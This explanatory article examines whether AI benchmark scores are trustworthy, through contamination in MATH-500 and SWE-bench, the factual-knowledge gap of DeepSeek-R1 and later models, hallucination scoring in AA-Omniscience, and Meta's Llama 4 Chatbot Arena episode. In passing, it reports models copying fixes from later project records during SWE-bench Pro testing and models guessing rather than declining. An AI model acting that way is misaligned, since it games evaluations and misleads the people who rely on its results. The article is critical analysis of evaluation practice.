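When shown only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% correctly. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the model, it answered 2% correctly. The Minerva row is an exception showing that models don't always memorise public questions. That test had been public since 2022, but Qwen had memorised hardly any of it.

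Wu and colleagues think the likely source is the code-sharing website GitHub, where people store benchmark problems next to their official solutions. If so, the contamination could have happened without anyone at Alibaba intending it.

To test the alternative explanation that Qwen was so strong at mathematics that any training helped, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which could not have been in anyone's training data. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily on these problems, but random rewards produced no reliable gain. Qwen also learned more from the correct rewards than Llama did, so it appears to have been better at mathematics as well as contaminated. DeepSeek had built most of its distilled R1 models on Qwen2.5, so memorization may account for part of their high MATH scores too.

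### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

Coding tests had the same problem on a larger scale. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Each task gives a model a user's bug report or feature request, along with the code as it stood at the time. The model must change the code to pass two sets of automatic checks that it cannot see. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and the other tests whether anything else has broken.

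Many SWE-bench tasks were unclear or had faulty checks. OpenAI hired software developers to review 1,699 of them, with three developers on each task, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Nearly every launch announcement came to quote a score on it. By February 2026, followers were doing very well on the test. The programmer Simon Willison described a leaderboard from that month that used the same prompt for every model. MiniMax M2.5 came third, and models from Z.AI, Moonshot and DeepSeek were also in the top ten. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.2, was sixth.

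On February 23, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the instructions never mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. Other tests checked for features that the instructions didn't request.

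OpenAI also found contamination when it had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions word for word. Given only a task's ID number, Gemini reproduced the description and the fix. OpenAI had an interest in retiring a test on which rivals were ahead of it, but it published the exchanges, and they are hard to explain without contamination.

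The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the test, and OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably, so the true share could be higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the test "Flawed". A model that failed all 82 would score at most 84%. Yet Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% when the testing company retired the test in September 2026. Claude failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82, and DeepSeek at least 64. The models may have memorized the real fixes or become better at predicting what a project's maintainers would do. Either way, the last dozen points of both the leader's and the follower's scores are poor evidence of skill at fixing unfamiliar software.

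METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, also had four maintainers from three of the projects review solutions that had passed the checks. It found that the maintainers would not have accepted many of them.

OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It has longer tasks, and OpenAI had found less contamination in it. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the test, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of later changes. Clean training data would not prevent this cheating,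 which happens during the test. Epoch AI deletes those records before it runs a model.

Both tests had taken their tasks and checks from public projects, whose developers had written them for each other. Newer tests put more work into grading. FrontierCode 2.0, for example, measures whether a maintainer would accept the change. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* gives instructions that read like ordinary messages, and an AI agent writes checks to suit each solution, so a solution shouldn't fail for using a different function name. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish its audits and leakage checks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset that exists.

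### When the leaders are contaminated too

Defenders of the followers can reply that OpenAI found contamination in models from three leading American companies, including its own, and tested no Chinese models. If every model's score is inflated, a follower looks better than it should against the leaders only if its score is inflated more than theirs. Evidence that a follower's model is contaminated therefore doesn't prove that its parity is false.

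Contamination can narrow the gap between a leader and a follower even when it affects both equally. Suppose the leader's true accuracy is 90%, the follower's is 60%, and each has memorised the same 20% of the test. They score 92% and 68%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 24, because the follower would otherwise have missed more of the memorised questions. Contamination alone can't easily close a gap that large, since the follower would have to memorise 80% of the test to tie with the leader at 92%. A five-point gap is much easier to hide. A follower with a true accuracy of 80% could match an uncontaminated leader at 85% by memorising a quarter of the questions.

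The important measure, then, is how far each model's score falls on new problems. Some tests add new problems continually. SWE-bench Live takes them from a wide range of projects, and SWE-rebench publishes monthly results on tasks from recent changes to software on GitHub. The table compares two months of SWE-rebench results with Vals AI's scores on SWE-bench Verified, which come from the same simple harness for every model. The January figures are from AI-Radar and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)*, and the February figures are from AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench*.

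| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2026 (48 tasks) | SWE-rebench, February 2026 (57 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 51.7% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort on SWE-rebench) | 75.8% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 46.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.4% | 43.8% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 74.2% | 39.6% | 54.6% |
| GLM-5 | 71.4% | 42.1% | 62.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.0% | 37.9% | – |
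| DeepSeek V3.2 | 67.6% | – | 60.9% |

Every model scored lower on the new tasks, but those tasks may simply be harder. Their difficulty clearly varies, since Claude Opus 4.6 gained almost 14 points from one month to the next, so the gaps between models are more informative than the drops. MiniMax M2.5 was 4 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the old test, and 12 and 11 points behind on the new ones. Kimi K2.5's gap grew from 8 points to 14 in January. GLM-5's grew from 7 to 10 in January and then shrank to under 3 in February, and DeepSeek V3.2 was much closer to the leader on February's tasks than on the old test. Followers were not the only ones whose scores fell, since Claude Opus 4.5 dropped 33 points in January, more than GLM-5 did.

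These samples are small enough that one task out of 48 is worth two points. Wizwand lists standard errors of about one to two points, which are too small to include chance variation in which tasks came up that month. For a model that solves half the tasks, that variation alone would add an error of about seven points, though less when comparing models on the same tasks. The website AI Productivity treats Claude Opus 4.6's three-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro in February as a sign of contamination because the two had practically tied on the older test, but three points is fewer than two tasks out of 57.

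MiniMax M2.5 is the follower whose old score most likely overstated its ability, because its gap widened by a similar amount in both months. But the cause could be tuning to the 12 Python projects in SWE-bench Verified rather than memorised fixes.

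## DeepSeek-R1 and knowledge of rare facts

A follower's model can match the leader's on difficult tests, with no suspicion of contamination, and still contain much less factual knowledge. DeepSeek's own results in *DeepSeek-R1* show this for R1, whose release in January 2025 unsettled American investors and politicians. DeepSeek-V3 is built on the same base model as R1 but without its reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-4o also lacks such training, and o1-mini is a smaller, cheaper relative of o1.

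| Test (% correct) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o1-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 9.3 | 63.6 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 74.6 | 90.0 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 | 32.9 | 53.8 | 63.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 71.5 | 49.9 | 60.0 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | 24.9 | 30.1 | 38.2 | 7.0 | 47.0 |

R1 was within a point of o1 on both mathematics tests and slightly ahead on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, R1 got 30.1% right and o1 got 47.0%. Even GPT-4o, which solved fewer than one AIME problem in ten, did better than R1 on SimpleQA. DeepSeek took o1's figures from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the two companies may not have run the tests identically. Differences in testing are unlikely to explain a 17-point gap, and the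 chance error on a test of this size is under one point.

OpenAI published SimpleQA in late 2024. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), it has 4,326 questions on subjects from science to television, and OpenAI designed it to be hard for frontier models. One question is who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (the answer is Michio Sugeno). The question writers selected questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 models sometimes got wrong, so any bias from this selection should have worked against OpenAI's models.

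Most of the gap probably existed before either company trained its model to reason. V3 was already 13 points behind GPT-4o, the most likely starting point for o1, although OpenAI hasn't confirmed that. The gap also depended on the language. On a Chinese counterpart of SimpleQA, V3 scored 68.0%, R1 63.7% and GPT-4o 58.7%. DeepSeek had trained on a lot of Chinese text, so its models had learned more of the facts that Chinese writers often mention.

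### Why rare facts are hard to catch up on

A single mention in the pre-training text is rarely enough for a model to learn a fact. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) searched large pre-training collections for documents that mentioned both the subject of a quiz question and its answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around ten thousand. To test whether questions about rare facts were simply harder, the researchers also deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a smaller model, and its accuracy on those questions fell. Larger models did better, but the researchers extrapolated that a model would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on the rarest facts.

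The link with size arises because a model stores facts in its parameters, and each parameter can hold only a limited amount of information. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, measured this limit with biographies of invented people, because they could calculate exactly how much information the text contained. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times. A birth date drawn from 12 months, 28 days and 200 years contains log₂(12 × 28 × 200) ≈ 16 bits, so storing it would take at least about eight parameters.

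DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such models store nearly as much as ordinary models of the same total size, so the total matters here. At two bits per parameter, V3 could hold 1.3 trillion bits, far more than the answers to SimpleQA require. But it also had to learn everything else in its training text, and it would have seen most rare facts far fewer than 100 times. In their experiments, when seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of up to 20. A follower's model could therefore learn more facts if it were larger or trained on better data, though these results come from uniform, invented biographies and may not carry over exactly to web text.

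Reasoning training does little to help models answer questions about rare facts. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for correct answers to mathematics, coding and science problems. This can teach a model to check its work or try another method, but reasoning alone can't reveal who won an award. From V3 to R1, the AIME score rose by 41 points and the SimpleQA score by 5. The small SimpleQA gain may come from better recall, since a model that reasons at length can consider several candidates before it answers. OpenAI's o1-mini is the extreme case, scoring 90.0% on MATH-500 and 7.0% on SimpleQA.

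DeepSeek also tested the model at intermediate stages of training, and the results suggest that a SimpleQA score depends on more than the facts a model has stored. After fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, an early version scored 17.8%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems then raised this to 28.2%. Those problems can hardly have taught the model the answers to another tenth of SimpleQA's questions, so it must have already stored many of these facts but failed to produce them.

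Training a model to reason also costs far less than adding many rare facts. DeepSeek estimates that all of R1's reasoning training, including R1-Zero and data preparation, took $294,000 of rented computing time. To add many rare facts, it would have had to change V3's pre-training, which processed 14.8 trillion tokens. Distillation isn't much of a shortcut, because the teacher model's answers contain only the facts that the prompts touched on.

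### Tests that count wrong answers

SimpleQA itself had faults. Some of its reference answers were wrong, and it had too many questions on certain subjects, according to *SimpleQA Verified* (2025). The researchers filtered and corrected the questions, kept 1,000 of them, and improved the instructions for the language model that marks the answers. Models take the test without search or other tools. The main score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share it gets right of those it attempts. It works out as

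F1 = 2 × correct / (questions + attempts)

so a model gains a little by declining a question it would have got wrong.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar test of facts that many users have shown interest in. The test uses only questions whose answers Wikipedia supports, and it leaves out those that models answered easily. Since nearly every developer trains on Wikipedia, a wrong answer usually means that the model was trained on the fact but didn't retain it.

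AA-Omniscience, the factual test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, penalizes wrong answers more heavily. Jackson, Keating and colleagues' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. A language model wrote the questions from academic and industry sources. The score, which can range from −100 to 100, is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones per 100 questions, with declining counted as zero. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part.

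Suppose two models each take 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong | 50 | 15 |
| Declined | 10 | 50 |
| AA-Omniscience score | −10 | +20 |
| Hallucination rate | 50/60 = 83% | 15/65 = 23% |
| F1 | 42% | 47% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, though perhaps partly by guessing, but someone who can't check the answers would be better off with Model B. The two models are 30 points apart on the AA-Omniscience score and 5 points apart on F1, while plain accuracy favours Model A. A low hallucination rate is not evidence of knowledge. In September 2026, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

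When the test came out in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, led by Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Some followers' models with strong overall scores, including MiniMax M2, did badly, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, then over a year old, did well. Artificial Analysis (2025) explains that Llama beat larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate, though still 51%, was one of the lowest.

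The Decoder reported that accuracy rises strongly with a model's size, but the hallucination rate does not fall. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano, with 9 billion parameters, scored higher than some much larger models because it guessed less. A small model can also do well on an index that mostly tests skills other than recalling facts. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B came within a point of a DeepSeek V4 Pro model with 1.7 trillion parameters on the overall Artificial Analysis index, a result that Willison called astonishing. The DeepSeek model has about 63 times as many parameters in which to store facts.

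Contamination appears to have had little effect on AA-Omniscience scores. Artificial Analysis published a tenth of the original questions and kept the rest private. In October 2026 it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions of a revised version. The average difference was 0.2 points and the correlation was 0.991. If many developers had trained on the public questions, their models should have scored noticeably higher on them.

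### The gap in 2026

By the end of April 2026, two open-weight models were six points behind the leader on the overall index, and a third, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was eight points behind. But the gaps on AA-Omniscience were much larger, as Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) pointed out. Moonshot then released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion for K2.6. All the scores below are from the original 6,000-question version of AA-Omniscience.

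| Model | Weights | Result published | Score | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | April | −10 | – | – |
| Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro | Open | April | +4 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | April | +6 | 33% | 39% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | July | +18 | 46% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | April | +20 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | April | +26 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | April | +33 | – | – |
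| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | September | +43 | 67% | about 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | September | +44 | – | – |

Kimi K3 answered 13 more questions in every hundred correctly than K2.6 did, as one would expect from a model nearly three times the size, though Moonshot may also have improved the training data. Artificial Analysis (2026) judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5 overall, and the two also scored about the same on this test. However, K3 guessed more often than K2.6 when it did not know the answer. With K2.6's hallucination rate, K3 would have scored about +25.

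K3 still trailed the best closed models. Claude Fable 5, which was already available when K3 appeared, had an accuracy of 65%, 19 points above K3's. Even models with a trillion parameters or more could score poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, scored 16 points below the smaller Kimi K2.6, and Artificial Analysis attributed its poor result to frequent hallucination. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their lead comes from size and how much from better data.

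The hallucination rate for Fable 5.1 in the table follows from its other two results. If it got 67% of the questions right and scored 43, it must have got 24% wrong, out of the 33% it failed to answer correctly. By this measure, when the leader failed to answer correctly, it was more likely than Kimi K3 to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It gave fewer wrong answers in total only because it answered more questions correctly.

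In October, Artificial Analysis cut the test to 3,000 questions by removing questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page from the start of November ranks Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, which implies about 59 right and 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, compared with 68 right and 22 wrong for Fable 5.1. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a hallucination rate of 4%.

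Kimi K3.1 Pro, now the leading open-weight model, has probably not changed the gap in accuracy much. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as K3 with further post-training and reports that it passed GPT-6 Astra on the overall index in October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3. Post-training could have made the model better at declining to answer, which alone could raise its score considerably. If K3 had declined every question it got wrong, it would have scored 46, slightly above Astra's 44, without learning any new facts. But it would still have answered a fifth fewer of all the questions correctly than Fable 5.1. K3.1 Pro's 31-point deficit on HLE-Diamond is consistent with a lasting gap in knowledge, although only half of that test's 1,000 questions test knowledge and the other half test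 reasoning.

### Whether search makes up for it

Defenders of the followers can answer that few people need a model to recite facts from memory, because a chatbot can search the web. R1's results give this some support. R1 was 8 points behind GPT-4o on SimpleQA, but it scored 82.5% to GPT-4o's 80.5% on FRAMES, which DeepSeek used to test question-answering over long documents. Kandpal and colleagues also found that when they gave a model relevant documents, its accuracy depended much less on how often a fact had appeared in training.

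Search almost eliminates the gap on SimpleQA. DeepSeek reported on its page for DeepSeek-V3.1 (August 2025) that the May 2025 revision of R1 scored 92.3% with a search tool. OpenAI had reported 90% for a version of GPT-4o with search and 88% for one of GPT-4o mini, so model size hardly mattered. These questions suit search well because each one includes the name of its subject, and one query will often find the answer. The test is also public, so a search might return the question along with its answer.

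Questions that give only indirect clues are much harder. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI wrote 1,266 of them for *BrowseComp*, a test whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. The revised R1 got 8.9% with search. GPT-4o got 1.9% with browsing, while o1 got 9.9% without it, presumably by recalling enough to guess the answer and checking the guess against the clues. o1's combination of knowledge and reasoning therefore helped more than GPT-4o's access to the web.

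Followers were able to close this gap. OpenAI trained Deep Research to browse, and it scored 51.5% on BrowseComp. In November 2025, Moonshot reported 60.2% for Kimi K2 Thinking, against 54.9% for GPT-5. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models to search, much as they do for mathematics, and the models don't need to store more facts.

Stored knowledge still matters when a model can't search or fails to recognise that it should. Some companies run models on networks without internet access, and many professional sources are not on the open web. Searching also takes time and money, which adds up when a task depends on hundreds of small facts. Even when search is available, a programming assistant that has never learned that a library contains a suitable function may write a poor replacement without looking for one. AA-Omniscience gives models no tools, so it doesn't measure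 how often they would search, but a model that guesses on half or more of the questions it can't answer may well skip some searches it needs. On the figures above, that concern applies to Claude Fable 5.1 at least as much as to Kimi K3.

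## Meta's Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

A tester can mark a SimpleQA answer against the correct one, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no single correct answer. The Chatbot Arena compares models by visitors' votes instead. A visitor types any question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better answer or declares a tie. LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, opened the site in May 2023, and within two years it had collected over three million votes. The organisation that runs it was called LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena.

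### How votes become ratings

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore gives every model a rating and assumes that the chance of model A winning a vote against model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Chatbot Arena calculates its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players and sports teams. The calculation finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, a 200-point lead should give it 76%, and a 10-point lead only 51%. Two models that have never been matched directly can still be compared through opponents they share.

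Each rating has a margin of error, and Arena gives models the same rank when it can't separate them. Willison's *25 posts tagged "chatbot-arena"* includes the leaderboard for April 17, 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 1439, and four models rated 1392 to 1407 shared second place.

Voters also tend to like long answers with headings, lists and bold text. Arena's "style control" adds these features to the formula to estimate their effect on votes and remove it from the ratings. It corrects only for the features it measures, so a flattering or chatty tone, for example, could still win votes.

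### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's models had trailed OpenAI's and Google's before it released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, on the first weekend of April 2025. In the launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on many widely reported benchmarks. Meta also reported a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, which put Maverick second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

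Meta's announcement said that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that Meta had labelled this version as optimised for conversation, and that testers noticed it was not the model people could download. Other users had already found that Maverick behaved quite differently outside the Arena, even with the instructions Meta recommended. Interconnects' *Llama 4* calls Meta's failure to release the tested model a major slight to its community.

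Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the questions, answers and votes. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder (2025). The experimental version fell from second place to fifth with style control on.

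Arena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on April 12. Ranks exaggerate differences where many models have similar ratings, and The Decoder noted that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that many people preferred for work. Still, a fall of 30 places is hard to dismiss. Length and formatting probably don't explain all of the drop, since correcting for them had lowered the experimental version by only three places. The rest could come from tone or from a real difference in the quality of the answers.

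Meta also faced an accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the uneven quality on services that had not yet set the model up properly. Setup problems could partly explain uneven quality in the first few days after a release, but they don't explain the Arena result, because Meta had entered a different model from the one it released.

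Tests of the released model gave mixed results. Artificial Analysis first scored Maverick at 49 on the index it used then, one point below GPT-4o, four below DeepSeek's V3 and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It later began to accept multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", which raised Maverick to 50 and the smaller Scout model from 36 to 43. Maverick was therefore about level with GPT-4o on this index, whereas Meta had claimed that it beat GPT-4o on many other benchmarks. Maverick did poorly on long documents, although Meta advertised that it could handle a million tokens. On Fiction.live's story comprehension test, it scored 28.1% at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%.

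### What Meta's leaders said later

At the end of April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, discussed the leaderboard in a podcast interview, Patel's *Mark Zuckerberg*. By then the public Maverick was in 35th place. Zuckerberg said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning. He also said that optimising too much for benchmarks like this one had misled Meta, because the results didn't match what people valued in its own assistant. If he is right about how easy the tuning was, the score of 1417 was weak evidence that Meta had caught up.

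Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This suggests that the practice extended beyond the Arena, though the published accounts don't identify the other tests. If a company picks the best version for each test, its results table describes a model that nobody can use. Suppose one version scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80. The table would show 80 for both, although each version averages 70.

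LeCun was not a neutral witness, since he was leaving to start a rival company, thought large language models were a dead end, and openly criticised Meta's new AI leadership. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* adds that, by his own account, he had almost nothing to do with the language models after the first Llama, so he may have known of the testing only second-hand. But his account fits what Meta's announcement disclosed about the Arena. It also doesn't contradict Al-Dahle, since a company can use different versions of a model for different tests without training any of them on the test questions. LeCun said Zuckerberg was very upset, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation.

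### The Leaderboard Illusion

At the end of April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the Arena's own rules had encouraged this kind of thing. They examined records of two million contests and 243 public models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that had entered several models, and they began the study after noticing that one of the company's models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclosed their interest in the outcome.

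Developers could test unreleased models on the site under code names. To identify the developers, the researchers ran a program that visited the Arena about 150 times a day between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each conversation who they were. Arena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so this shouldn't have affected the ratings. The researchers attributed 27 private models to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They attributed another 16 to Meta on a separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing its total to 43. Models sometimes name the wrong company when asked who made them, so a few attributions may be wrong. Arena's published reply disputed several of the paper's figures but not this one.

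Developers received their private models' results and could withdraw any they didn't like without the public seeing the scores. The researchers found no private models from universities. They suspected that the leading companies had been testing models this way for some time. On November 14, 2024, a Google model took first place. An OpenAI model replaced it on the 20th, and another Google model took the lead a day later. Google probably didn't develop a better model from scratch in that week.

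The second complaint was about unequal access to data. A developer that serves its own model to the site sees every question visitors ask that model, so it collects more questions if it has more models there or the site shows them more often. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in as many as 34% of a day's contests, while the maximum for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%.

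Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of votes. The researchers' figures add up to a similar share, 38.6%, when they include the 8.9% counted separately for 41 fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights. Arena also said that it deliberately showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors preferred this. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it gives the leading developers more data they can use to stay ahead.

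Training on old Arena questions helps a model answer new ones because visitors repeat questions. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. To measure how much a developer could gain from this training, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a Cohere base model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of the training data that came from the Arena. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena visitors. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked the better.

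| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% relative gain that the paper's abstract mentions. In absolute terms, the model won 26 more contests in every hundred, which would raise its rating by about 200 points. Its scores on MMLU, the academic multiple-choice test, didn't rise. Gudibande and colleagues had found much the same two years earlier with models trained on ChatGPT's conversations.

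Arena objected that the experiment shows nothing about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's. But a correlation across existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena data would gain as much with human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena data raises scores on a test that ranks models much as the Arena does, but the 200 points are not an estimate of the gain on the Arena itself.

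The researchers' last complaint was about retired models. Arena had officially listed 47 as retired, but they found 205 that it had almost stopped showing. This affected 80% of proprietary models and between 88% and 89% of open ones, a fairly small difference. Retiring models could still distort the ratings, because the questions change over time. Non-English questions rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, so a model that was good at other languages but retired early would have had little chance to benefit.

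### The best of 27

A developer that tests many versions and publishes the best score will tend to publish a score that is too high, even if the versions are equally good. Each measured rating includes some error from the limited number of votes, and the highest of several ratings is likely to be one that this error raised.

Suppose 27 versions have the same true rating and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one error is below x standard deviations. The probability that all 27 are below x is Φ(x)²⁷. At x = 1.95, Φ is about 0.974, and 0.974 multiplied by itself 27 times is about one half. So half the time the luckiest version scores at least 1.95σ too high. The average excess is

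E[max] = σ ∫ x d(Φ(x)²⁷) ≈ 2.0σ

The size of σ depends on the number of votes. On the leaderboard of April 17, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 3,325 votes and a 95% interval from 13 points below its rating to 10 above, which makes σ about 5.9 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Average excess of the best score | In points, if σ = 5.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 9 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 12 |
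| 50 | 2.25σ | 13 |

Twelve points corresponds to fewer than two extra votes in a hundred. That much luck could decide a close race for first place, but it can't explain why the two Mavericks ranked 30 places apart. No one outside Meta and Arena knows what the 27 versions scored, or whether the one that scored 1417 was the best.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by submitting the same small Cohere model twice without telling Arena. The two copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose to publish only the higher rating benefits from that noise. With the wider margins in this experiment, σ was about 11 points, and the best of 27 ratings would have been about 22 points too high.

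### What the two sides disagreed about

The paper also simulated choosing among model versions, but its results are not entirely clear. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another about 50 points from 20. Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* criticized an earlier version of the simulation, which it said showed 100 points from 20. According to Arena, the simulation just drew random numbers around 1200, so the spread the researchers chose determined the gain. Arena's own simulation, which used identical versions and real data from the site, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This is close to the 13 points in the table above. Arena added that the advantage disappears as new votes come in, because they are independent of the lucky ones.

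According to The Decoder, the researchers replied that assuming identical versions is unrealistic, because a developer's versions often differ in ability. They had also tested this with two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The two versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them.

Real differences between the versions make the total gain larger but the share due to luck smaller. If the true ratings of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement error were still 5.9, the best measured score would be about 42 points above the versions' average. Only about 3 of those points would be luck, and the other 38 or so would remain after any number of new votes.

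Arena regards those 38 points as legitimate because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help a developer find its best model. That would be convincing if Arena votes measured general quality, but a version can also gain 38 lasting points by using more emoticons. In that case, the leaderboard rewards a company for having 27 attempts at pleasing Arena's visitors, and a rival with one attempt could have the better model and rank lower. Arena said any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

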